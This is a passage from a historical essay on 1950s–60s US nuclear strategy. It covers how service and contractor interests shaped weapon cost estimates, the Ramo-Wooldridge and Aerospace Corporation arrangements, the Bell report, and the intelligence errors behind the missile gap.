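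Sincere disagreement mattered too, because the central question was partly about values. An analyst had to judge how much to spend on reducing deaths in a war that might never happen, and whether doing so made the war more likely, and no calculation could settle that. Both Johnson's group and Wohlstetter and Rowen also gave reasons that their opponents could check, and each conceded points that weakened their own case.

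The argument that funding shaped conclusions is most persuasive when applied to what each group left unlimited. The Navy's planners proposed a limit on nuclear forces, which were mostly the Air Force's, but none on conventional forces, in which the Navy had a large share. Wohlstetter and Rowen found savings in particular aircraft and ships but wanted a larger nuclear force overall. Neither group told its sponsor to manage with less money in total. This is only a pattern, and none of these documents shows a civilian changing a conclusion to satisfy an admiral or a general.

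A change of client allows one more comparison. Early in 1961 McNamara heard a long briefing on WSEG-50, which impressed him and may have been more favorable to the Navy's strategy than the written report. A few days later he heard RAND's case for counterforce, which influenced him more. That September he advised President Kennedy to reject minimum deterrence because it could not destroy important military targets or protect allies. He still supported 41 Polaris submarines, close to Burke's figure, and later settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a compromise with the Air Force, which wanted many more.

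By December 1964 McNamara was telling President Johnson that 400 weapons could kill nearly 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy almost three quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number would add little. That damage, including roughly 60 million deaths, would meet Wohlstetter and Rowen's standard for deterrence with a force small enough to satisfy Burke. McNamara and his advisers, who included economists from RAND, now used this "assured destruction" standard to judge how large the nuclear forces should be. McNamara had to hold down the budgets of all three services, which may have made a limit more attractive. He and his advisers had also lived through the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force could not promise to destroy every Soviet missile on the island.

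## How did defence contractors' interests enter the analysis?

Anyone comparing Polaris with Minuteman, or either missile with a bomber, had to know what the weapons would cost, when they would be ready and how well they would work. In the late 1950s this information consisted mostly of forecasts, many of them from companies that hoped to build the weapons. A strategist with no stake in the choice could therefore repeat a company's optimistic forecasts in good faith.

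Planners inside the companies had a product to sell, and some firms depended heavily on military orders. According to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell report after the bureau's director, David Bell, these orders made up 5 percent of 1958 sales at General Motors, 67 percent at Beech Aircraft and 99.2 percent at the Martin Company. Firms like Martin competed hard for early research contracts because the knowledge they gained put them in a good position to win production orders later.

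A nonprofit such as RAND needed the Air Force to keep renewing its contract, but it earned no more if the Air Force chose one company's missile over another's. RAND's analysts therefore risked less than the manufacturer's own staff when they predicted that a weapon would be late or expensive. Bell and his colleagues pointed out that the managers of nonprofits also had a strong interest in keeping their institutions going. This gave them a reason to avoid offending the client, but little reason to believe a manufacturer's claims.

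### Estimates that were nearly always too low

The best evidence on these forecasts comes from RAND, where Andrew Marshall and the economist William Meckling wrote up a study in 1959 of how estimates for new weapons had changed during development. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) used data that Eugene Brussell had collected on 22 military aircraft and missiles. For each one, Marshall and Meckling divided the latest estimate of its average production cost by the earliest, so a ratio of 3 means that the estimate had tripled.

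Inflation and smaller orders explain part of the increase. Each aircraft usually costs less to make as a factory builds more of them, and the services tended to buy fewer than they had planned, largely because the price had gone up. Brussell and another researcher, Robert Summers, each adjusted the ratios for both effects. The adjustments took some judgment, so Marshall and Meckling printed both sets of results.

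| Type of weapon | Number | Average ratio before adjustment | Average ratio after adjustment (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo aircraft and tankers | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 and 2.7 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 and 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 and 2.4 |

A single missile, with a ratio of 57.6, accounts for much of the unadjusted average. It was probably the missile in Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror" whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. After adjustment, the highest ratio for any missile was 14.7 in one version and 7.1 in the other.

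The data were rough. Some of the latest figures were actual costs, but others were still estimates, because the services had cancelled the weapon or had not finished developing it. The earliest figures also came from different stages of development. Marshall and Meckling thought that these defects, on balance, made the increases look smaller than they were.

The errors were largest for the newest technology. Technical experts sorted the 22 weapons by the size of the advance each required. The average adjusted ratio was about 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and between 3.4 and 5 for large ones. Cargo aircraft often used engines that were already flying on other planes, while the missiles needed new guidance, electronics and rockets.

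Weapons were also late. The ten systems for which Marshall and Meckling had dates entered service an average of two years after the early predictions, and one was five years late. Development took about one and a half times as long as forecast. None of the ten had received less money than its original plan called for, although the usual excuse for delays was that the government had cut funding.

Forecasts of performance, such as speed and range, were much more accurate. Most of the 22 weapons fell short in some way, usually in reliability, but the shortfalls were small compared with the cost increases. The services punished contractors more severely for missing a performance requirement than for missing a budget or a deadline, so troubled projects usually ran over budget or finished late.

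### How a low estimate changes a choice

Optimistic cost estimates distort a comparison between weapons mainly when some are more optimistic than others. In an invented example using the RAND averages, an analyst has to choose between a bomber force and a missile force that would do the same damage. The makers estimate production costs of $3 billion for the bombers and $2.4 billion for the missiles, so the missiles look a fifth cheaper.

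Now suppose each estimate rises by the average ratio for its type. With the lower set of ratios, 2.7 for bombers and 4.1 for missiles, the bombers cost $8.1 billion and the missiles about $9.8 billion. With the higher set, the bombers cost $10.2 billion and the missiles about $15.4 billion. The bombers are cheaper in both cases, although the analyst's arithmetic was correct and the analyst may never have dealt with a contractor. If both estimates had tripled, the missiles would still have been a fifth cheaper.

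An analyst who knew the averages could correct for them, but individual weapons varied too much for the correction to be reliable. The adjusted ratios for missiles in the lower set ran from 0.8 to 7.1, so the missile force in the example might cost anything from $1.9 billion to $17 billion. Marshall and Meckling suggested that each estimate include figures for its likely bias and error. They also expected the second generation of missiles to do better than the first, so the early ratios may have overstated Minuteman's likely cost overrun.

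These errors favoured new weapons over familiar ones. They did not help any one school of strategy in particular, because the Navy's finite deterrent and the Air Force's counterforce plans both relied on new missiles. Wohlstetter used his colleagues' findings to warn readers against the claims for both Polaris and Minuteman. Minuteman was an Air Force missile and he advised the Air Force, so this was awkward to publish, though officers who preferred bombers may have welcomed it.

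Forecasters also made mistakes that contractors did not cause. Around 1950, American planners were intent on developing intercontinental missiles that flew like pilotless aircraft, and had not foreseen how quickly hydrogen warheads would make ballistic missiles the better choice. An accurate cost estimate would not have prevented that mistake.

### Why the errors ran in one direction

Marshall and Meckling expected estimates to contain large errors in a period of rapid technical change, but they needed to explain why so few were too high. They blamed incentives on both sides of the contract. Companies wanted the services to accept their proposals, and the services wanted the Defense Department and Congress to approve them, so both had a reason to prefer low estimates.

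The usual contract, known as cost-plus-fixed-fee, did little to discourage low estimates. The government repaid whatever the company spent and added an agreed fee, so a firm that won a contract with a low estimate lost very little when the work cost more.

It was also hard to prove that an estimator had been wrong. Estimators worked out the cost of the current design, and the design nearly always changed. A guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or a test programme might need 45 missiles instead of 15. The estimator could then say that the first figure was for a different weapon. But decision-makers had used that figure as the price of getting a certain performance by a certain date, and Marshall and Meckling noted that they generally did so with the estimators' active support.

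This explanation is convincing, but the RAND figures do not test it directly. A direct test would compare companies' estimates with those of equally skilled engineers who had nothing to gain. Some design changes came from the Air Force, which wanted better weapons as its view of the enemy changed. Choosing the lowest estimate can also produce a bias even when every firm is honest. Suppose five firms honestly estimate the cost of a $100 million project at $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140 million. The average is right, but if the government picks the lowest, the project will cost $40 million more than expected. Honest errors would have to be enormous for this to make actual costs four or six times the estimates, so incentives probably account for much of the gap.

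### Panels, boards and retired officers

Companies could also influence advice through the people who gave it. In 1953 Trevor Gardner, a senior civilian in the Air Force, helped set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to advise on long-range missiles. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) recounts that Gardner gave the committee's paperwork and the daily management of its study to a new firm, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. He knew one of its founders, Simon Ramo, from their time at General Electric. In February 1954 the committee recommended putting "an unusually competent group of scientists and engineers" in technical charge of the missile programme, and by September Ramo-Wooldridge had that role.

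Von Neumann and his colleagues could have arrived at this idea without a contractor, even though the arrangement looks bad. They wanted something like the wartime project that had built the atomic bomb, and they doubted that the aircraft industry had enough good physicists. Officials also chose panels that would agree with them. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the missile programme, later said that he and Gardner had "loaded" a study group on cutting the programme's paperwork with people who would come up with the right answers.

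Company directors sat on the boards of universities and nonprofits that advised the government. The Bell report found this common and saw some good in it, because the organisations needed experienced trustees. But a trustee might help govern an advisory organisation while also directing a firm that hoped to benefit from its advice. The conflict-of-interest laws did not cover such people unless they were also government consultants.

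Former employment could also matter. Collbohm, RAND's president and a former Douglas engineer, embarrassed the Air Force by arguing publicly that the aircraft company Convair could build the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, without supervision from Ramo-Wooldridge. Loyalty to Douglas is a poor explanation, since Convair was one of its competitors, but he may have trusted aircraft engineers because he was one.

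Companies could also seek influence by hiring retired officers. A former general knew how the service made decisions and could get an appointment with the people who made them, and serving officers could see that industry might one day employ them too. Convair's president in the mid-1950s was Joseph McNarney, a retired general. His rank got him meetings with both Ramo and Schriever during the dispute over Atlas, but Convair still failed to get rid of Ramo-Wooldridge. Nonprofit institutions hired generals too. James McCormack, who had been the Air Force's first choice to run the missile programme, retired to become a vice president of MIT and then negotiated with the Air Force over who would manage its air defence computers. These two cases are too few to establish how often hiring retired officers changed anyone's advice.

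In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower called all these connections the "military-industrial complex" and warned of their influence. He also feared that for researchers a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity", a concern that applied to universities and nonprofits as much as to arms makers. His warning deserves some weight because he was a retired general who had just spent eight years approving defence budgets. But it was a judgment about a danger, and he gave no example of a study that a company had altered.

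### Ramo-Wooldridge

Ramo and his partner, Dean Wooldridge, founded their company in 1953 after leaving Hughes Aircraft. Thompson Products, which made parts for aircraft and missiles, was a major investor. When Schriever took command of the missile programme in August 1954, he chose to have separate companies make the main parts and put Ramo-Wooldridge in charge of systems engineering, the work of making the parts function together. He could instead have given the main contract to Convair, which had worked on Atlas since 1946, partly at its own expense, and later took part in the missile-gap campaign.

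Schriever thought Convair was keeping guidance and electronics work for itself despite having little experience of it. He also believed that the best scientists would not work for civil service salaries or take junior posts in an aircraft factory. Ramo-Wooldridge could give other contractors technical directions, and it supplied information to the boards that selected them. Johnson calls supplying this information a serious and possibly illegal departure from procurement policy, which reserved the choice of contractors for government officials.

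By December 1954 Convair was campaigning against the arrangement, with help from the Aircraft Industries Association. The companies complained that Ramo-Wooldridge was delaying a missile that was ready for production engineering, reducing competition, and learning secrets that would make it a dangerous rival. Schriever answered that separate contracts increased competition, because electronics firms could now bid directly. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Convair wanted the main contract and Schriever wanted to control the programme himself.

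On 24 February 1955 the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missile programme. This meant the firm would have no parts of its own to recommend, and its rivals would have less reason to fear it.

Its early technical work was impressive. Its engineers worked with outside scientists to replace Convair's design for the nose cone, which protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, with a blunter one. This cut the weight from about 7,000 to 3,500 pounds, so the planned missile could shrink from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and use three engines instead of five. An adviser paid by Convair might also have found the blunter design, but Convair had not, and it was already committed to its own.

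The ban became harder to maintain as the company grew. Ramo and Wooldridge believed they had to manufacture something, so they went into computers, semiconductors and aircraft parts. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the Air Force let them build hardware to test nose cones. Their missile division, by then called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), went on to build space probes. On 31 October 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products. The new company, later known as TRW, made STL a separate subsidiary with its own board, but this reassured few competitors.

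Rival contractors had been withholding information from Ramo-Wooldridge wherever they could because of its conflict of interest. Even an honest adviser would give worse advice without that information, so the conflict was a practical problem apart from any bias in the firm's advice.

### The Aerospace Corporation

Congress took up the complaints in February and March 1959, at hearings chaired by Chester Holifield. Witnesses attacked STL's "intimate and privileged position" with the Air Force, while Schriever and Ramo defended it. The House committee accepted that the early missile programme had succeeded. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) reports that the committee concluded STL must become a nonprofit if it was "to have any future with the Air Force". TRW's managers tried to sell the subsidiary to public investors, but Air Force Secretary James Douglas vetoed the plan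 because new owners would also want profits.

Douglas then asked a committee under Clark Millikan, of the California Institute of Technology, to study the problem. Several of its members had helped choose Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954, so they were partly judging their own decision. The committee found that STL had done a good job, but that the Air Force had given it too many tasks outside its main one. It recommended that a nonprofit corporation take over STL's planning, initial design and evaluation work, and its technical monitoring of contractors. Schriever agreed reluctantly because he feared losing STL's best people.

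The Aerospace Corporation was founded on 4 June 1960. It took over the space programmes and some of STL's staff, but Schriever insisted that STL keep its role in the ballistic missile programmes. STL, a subsidiary of a profit-making company, therefore remained the Air Force's technical adviser on the weapons that mattered most to the strategists.

Jensen, in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, explains how the new nonprofit form was supposed to help. Aerospace could pay no dividends and would risk its tax exemption if it went into business, so the contractors had less reason to see it as a threat. It promised to guard their trade secrets as carefully as its own, although it had to pass them to the government on request. Employees in sensitive posts had to tell top management about their outside interests. Jensen was the corporation's general counsel,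 so it is unsurprising that he thought the rules were working well, but they did address the reasons rivals had withheld information from Ramo-Wooldridge.

In October 1956 the Air Force asked thirteen contractors to propose how they would manage the engineering of SAGE, its computerised air defence system. The winner would be barred from bidding for production contracts. Only RCA applied, apparently because the other firms did not want to give up the chance to win those contracts. Air Force headquarters rejected RCA, and in 1958 a new nonprofit, MITRE, took the job.

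### What only the contractors knew

The best defence of the contractors is that nobody else knew enough to replace them. To predict what a guidance system would cost, an analyst needed its design and some experience of making one, and the engineers who had both usually worked for a company that wanted to build the system. A strategist at RAND who refused all company data would have had few other figures to use.

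Marshall and Meckling's results support part of this defence. They believed that companies could price a fixed design fairly well, and that most of the error came from later changes, which an outsider would also have struggled to foresee. Estimates for cargo aircraft, which used proven technology, were close to the final costs. Buyers could also often compare these planes with commercial aircraft, which would have made a low estimate easier to catch.

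Competition also exposed some mistakes, since an engineer from one firm could spot flaws in another's claims. Ramo-Wooldridge found the weakness in Convair's nose cone, and Convair quickly noticed that Ramo-Wooldridge was gaining a commercial advantage. But the government needed its own engineers to decide which rival was right. The contractors' knowledge was a good reason to ask them for facts but a much weaker reason to let them judge the result, especially if the government lacked that knowledge partly because contractors had hired away its staff.

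### The Bell report

In July 1961, President Kennedy asked for a review of research contracting. Bell delivered it on 30 April 1962, co-signed by McNamara and the heads of the space agency and other bodies that bought research. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year before the Second World War to more than $10 billion, over 80 percent of which went through outside organisations.

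The Bureau of the Budget found that many officials running large research programmes earned substantially less than the people who carried out minor parts of them under contract. For at least ten years the government had failed to attract its share of good young scientists and experienced weapons engineers. The Bureau proposed raising federal salaries to levels comparable with private ones, and applying the same standard to contractors' salaries wherever competition did not hold them down.

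Low pay was only one reason the government had lost expertise. Contractors often got the more interesting projects, while government laboratories did routine work and also had to check the contractors' work. Contractors' scientists could take their ideas directly to senior officials, but government scientists often could not. Hiring contractors had also let the government put off fixing its own laboratories. In places, above all in the Defense Department, the government had come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees do the work of top officials. If officials did not understand the technical advice, the adviser was in effect making the decision.

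The worst conflicts of interest arose when one organisation both advised on a weapon and hoped to supply it. By 1962 officials widely accepted that a firm contracted to give technical advice on a major item should not compete to build it. Bell and his colleagues wanted every department that bought much research to write a code of conduct for individuals and organisations. They admitted that nobody yet understood all the forms such conflicts could take.

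They also criticised "brochuremanship", the practice of writing elaborate proposals for weapons that the government had not yet properly specified. Companies put some of their best engineers on this work and usually passed the cost on to the government. The bureau recommended that officials study feasibility and settle the specifications before inviting proposals. It also wanted fixed prices where possible, and elsewhere larger fees for contractors who kept costs down, delivered sooner or produced better work. These changes would have weakened several of the incentives that Marshall and Meckling had blamed for low estimates.

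The bureau advised letting organisations like RAND work for a variety of clients, because close control by one agency could make them less objective. The Air Force had recently taken the opposite approach. In a policy statement that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed in December 1961, its secretary, Eugene Zuckert, called for procedures that would make RAND and the other Air Force nonprofits coordinate with the service before taking on work for anyone else.

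Bell and his colleagues thought the government should continue to rely heavily on outside organisations, while strengthening its own laboratories and keeping decisions about what to buy in the hands of full-time officials. The agency heads who signed the report ran the contracting system and could be expected to defend it, so their admissions of its faults are more persuasive than their endorsement of it. Kennedy approved the report and, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1962), urged Congress to raise federal pay that session.

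The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 1969 that outside organisations still handled about 80 percent of federal research and development money (*Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*). In 1981, the office still complained that contractors were too deeply involved in the basic management of government agencies (*Civil Servants and Contract Employees*).

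## Why did so many experts believe in the missile gap?

While contractors were underestimating what American missiles would cost, American intelligence agencies made an even bigger mistake about Soviet ones. Between 1957 and 1961 they forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but in mid-1961 it had only four launchers for them. An ICBM could carry a hydrogen bomb from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour.

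Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead in missiles the missile gap. The episode is a good test of whether interests distorted expert judgment. A high estimate of Soviet forces would help the Air Force argue for more missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy competed with it for the same money. The intelligence staffs of all three services recorded their disagreements, and analysts later established how many launchers the Soviet Union had at the time.

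The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret documents that the director of the CIA issued for the whole government. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird blame the worst exaggerations on the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. They also reprint an internal history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The CIA often opposed the Air Force in these arguments, so its account should be checked against the estimates themselves, several of which the State Department has published.

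### Where the number 500 came from

The missile gap grew out of an earlier false alarm about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and used the floor space of the Bison factory to estimate how fast production could grow. American studies suggested that an attack on the United States would take about 500 such bombers. The 1956 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have that many in four or five years.

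Ed Proctor, an economist at the CIA, had no authority to study Soviet bombers as weapons, but he could study what they cost. His staff looked at the numbers painted on Bison bombers in photographs. They found planes numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none with a number ending in 5 to 9. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the numbers suggested batches of five. By 1957 Proctor's staff were convinced that the bomber estimate was far too high.

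On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched the satellite Sputnik. The estimators dropped their forecasts of a large Soviet bomber force. On 12 November they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States was planning to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the old number.

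The matching numbers make this plausible, but the next year's estimate suggests a more ordinary origin. In the State Department's text of the 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, analysts credited the Soviet Union with the capacity to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that they had "selected arbitrarily" these quantities to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate probable stockpiles. The analysts were working out how fast a determined Soviet government could build missiles, but a politician who heard the numbers second-hand could easily take them for a prediction.

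### The forecasts and the later count

The table compares the main estimates with what analysts later found. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts are for missiles, and those from 1960 on are for launchers, which were a better measure of what the Soviet Union could fire at once.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Joint estimate or CIA view | Air Force | Army and Navy | Launchers later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
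| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 |
| 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Towards the low end of 140–200 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
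| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented, expecting faster growth | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1961 |

The December 1957 figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, who had helped prepare the estimates. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum.

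Nobody dissented from the number 500 in 1957. The services began to disagree formally in February 1960, and even then their forecasts for mid-1961 were close together. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, the Army and Navy only leaned towards the joint range's lower end of 140 missiles. Kaplan says they were already predicting just 50, but their much lower forecast appeared six months later, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, after analysts had searched hard for Soviet launch sites and found none.

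### Missiles that nobody could find

American analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but very little about production or deployment. Radar and other sensors tracked the missiles in flight, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test centres. But the U-2s never reached most of the places where launchers might be, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the debate.

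Soviet missile tests gave the first hint that the estimates were wrong. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs. A year later the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, consulted a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 20 to 30 firings since its last meeting, but there had been 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash effort. It still thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 or 500 missiles by late 1962.

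Hyland's panel, like almost everyone else, expected the Soviet Union to deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing, the SS-6. Stoertz's CIA review concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and keep developing better missiles. The SS-6 was huge and used extremely cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, so every launcher needed a lot of equipment. This made it an awkward weapon, although it was excellent for launching satellites. Each successful test therefore encouraged the Americans to expect a large deployment that the Soviet Union did not intend.

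In February 1960 the estimators had to use this evidence to estimate the number of Soviet launchers. Parkinson and Potter found that the estimators based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The estimators had also calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to attack American nuclear forces. RAND had made similar calculations in its studies of bomber bases to show what the United States should protect. The estimators used theirs to help predict what the Soviet Union would build, which was reasonable only if Soviet leaders wanted to do what American analysts feared most.

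That spring a committee examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, classed four others as possible, and rated none as probable. Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst who worked most closely with Proctor on the problem, thought that building the missile force in the estimates would have taken as many as 500,000 workers. There was no sign of such an effort. Air Force intelligence concluded that the search was missing the evidence. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

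Satellites gave analysts a way to show that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers. A single photograph could show that a launcher existed, but to rule out others, analysts had to look everywhere they might be, mostly along railways. In August 1960 a satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The images were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk in northern Russia. By the summer of 1961 it was becoming clear that most of the suspected sites either were not missile sites or had only just begun construction.

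Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, also reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had practically no ICBMs. In the June 1961 estimate, analysts cut their forecasts but admitted that they still could not tell whether the Soviet Union had few launchers or was hiding many. In early September a new Hyland panel put the number of working launchers at no more than 25, and on 21 September the official estimate became 10 to 25. Later work reduced it further, and by October 1963 analysts had concluded in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-6 at only four launchers.

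### Who spread the alarm?

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts to study shelters against nuclear attack. Its chairman was Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND. When he fell ill, Robert Sprague, the head of an electronics company, and William Foster, an executive of a chemical company, took over. Andrew Marshall of RAND worked on the staff. The committee went far beyond shelters, and in its report of 7 November it warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most of SAC on the ground. It proposed spending billions of dollars on protecting SAC, on more missiles and on shelters.

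The links between the Gaither committee and RAND are well documented. Kaplan treats Wohlstetter's 1956 report and the committee's advice on SAC as a single programme. In May 1958 Gaither and two associates invited Wohlstetter to give the talk that became "The Delicate Balance of Terror". RAND gained attention from the alarm, and companies like Sprague's could expect more military orders. It is only an inference that either prospect affected the committee's advice. Its members had access to secret estimates and, as Kaplan points out, had no way of knowing how little evidence supported them.

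Air Force intelligence was already pessimistic before Sputnik. On 30 September 1957 a special panel told the Air Force chief of staff that by 1963 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with little risk of devastating retaliation, by aiming three missiles at each SAC base and missile site. SAC's intelligence officers went further than even Air Force headquarters would. Around the end of the decade George Keegan, one of their leaders, gave briefings with photographs that supposedly showed missiles hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

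Keegan's theory was useful to SAC because hidden missiles were both a threat SAC had to survive and a long list of targets for it to destroy. But he also seems to have believed it. Kaplan traces Keegan's way of thinking to his early training in a group that imagined what the Soviet Union might be doing and then looked for evidence. People who already feared the worst were well suited to this work, so the Air Force could have got high estimates by selecting such people, without asking anyone to exaggerate.

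The best-documented case of a contractor's involvement concerns Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas missile. He had been president of the Air Force Association and an aide to Stuart Symington when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force. In 1958 he told Symington, by then a Democratic senator who hoped to become president, that the Soviet Union was testing far more ICBMs than the CIA admitted. Symington saw Dulles in late July and brought Lanphier with him on 6 August, when Stoertz took notes. Dulles had the claim checked, and at another meeting in mid-August an Air Force colonel reported that nothing supported it. On 29 August Symington gave Eisenhower a letter warning that the President's intelligence was wrong.

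Records confirm that the meetings took place, but the motives have to be inferred. Convair could expect more orders if the Soviet threat looked larger, and Symington could use the issue against a Republican president. Kaplan infers that both considerations mattered, and they may well have. But Lanphier could also have been honestly mistaken. One explanation at the time was that his Air Force sources had counted medium-range missiles, which the same radar in Turkey could detect.

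Lanphier also made the best argument yet against the gap, though he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Convair's experience suggested that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. If the Soviet Union had fired only six, it could not have 100 in service by 1959 or 1960, so either the test count or the official forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier blamed the count, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong.

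Joseph Alsop, an influential newspaper columnist, changed his mind at least twice. In May 1958 he argued that a surprise attack on American bases would be "astronomically difficult". Wohlstetter criticised him in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" for overestimating the number of bases by a factor of more than ten, and added in a footnote that Alsop's views had since changed. Alsop then became one of the main promoters of the missile gap. But on 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, he told readers of the *Washington Post* that the highest figure for Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50". Columnists benefit from alarming news and access to officials, and Alsop had both, but his last reversal suggests that he also cared whether the story was true.

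Even officials who wanted to calm the public accepted that there would be a gap. Neil McElroy, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, expected that the Soviet Union could soon have three ICBMs for every American one, but argued that SAC's bombers made this tolerable. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* called his attitude complacent and warned that the real gap might be much larger. McElroy served a president who wanted to hold down defence spending, so he had reason to prefer a lower estimate if he could find a credible one.

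When the government lowered its estimate of Soviet missiles in January 1960, senators suspected a trick. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, explained that the analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, demanded to know why the government had changed the basis for the estimate. Dulles answered that he had better evidence, but much of it came from sources he could not describe, and Congress did not know that the U-2 existed.

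Eisenhower knew how the bomber gap estimates had turned out, and he was harder to frighten. In 1958 he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, review the old estimates, and Goodpaster reported how many of their assumptions had proved false. Few people outside the government could have made the same check.

### What RAND's analysts knew

RAND's strategists preferred to talk about a deterrence gap, since they cared most about how much of SAC would survive an attack. To calculate that, they needed an estimate of how many missiles the Soviets had. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND. From then on, according to Kaplan, nearly everyone at RAND saw only the Air Force's estimates, which were higher than the rest of the government's, or SAC's, which were higher still.

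RAND was supposed to check the Air Force's thinking, but the way it tested its own conclusions had a serious weakness. Its analysts changed their assumptions to see whether the conclusions still held, a practice called sensitivity analysis. They had read that the Soviet Union might have 500 missiles, so they felt cautious when they tried 250 or 150. Suppose SAC had 50 bases and the Soviet Union needed three missiles for each. An attack with 500, 250 or 150 missiles would cover every base, so the conclusion would look solid. With 50 missiles, the attack would cover only 16 bases, and with four it would cover one.

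But RAND's dependence on Air Force figures cannot explain how the belief began. In 1957 and 1958 every agency accepted the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs. Even if Wohlstetter had seen every secret estimate before he published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in January 1959, he would have read that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was still within the range in the agencies' joint estimate. Its figures could have badly misled RAND only later, especially after August 1960, when the Army and Navy forecast 50.

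Wohlstetter had warned of this danger himself, though he was thinking of outsiders. In the same article he described how the British physicist Patrick Blackett had analysed nuclear war on the assumption that a hydrogen bomb was too heavy for a missile. The assumption was wrong and spoiled his calculations, but the truth was still secret when he wrote. By late 1960 RAND's strategists were in a similar position, because the government had not told them about the disagreement over Soviet missiles.

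Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst working in the Pentagon in 1961, said in an interview with The Real News Network that officials had told him about a corrected estimate although he had no clearance for it. It put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, "Not 40, not 160, not 1000". Only a handful of people at RAND had the necessary clearance. Ellsberg said he could not share the news with his colleagues, because they would all have lost their access if he had spread it.

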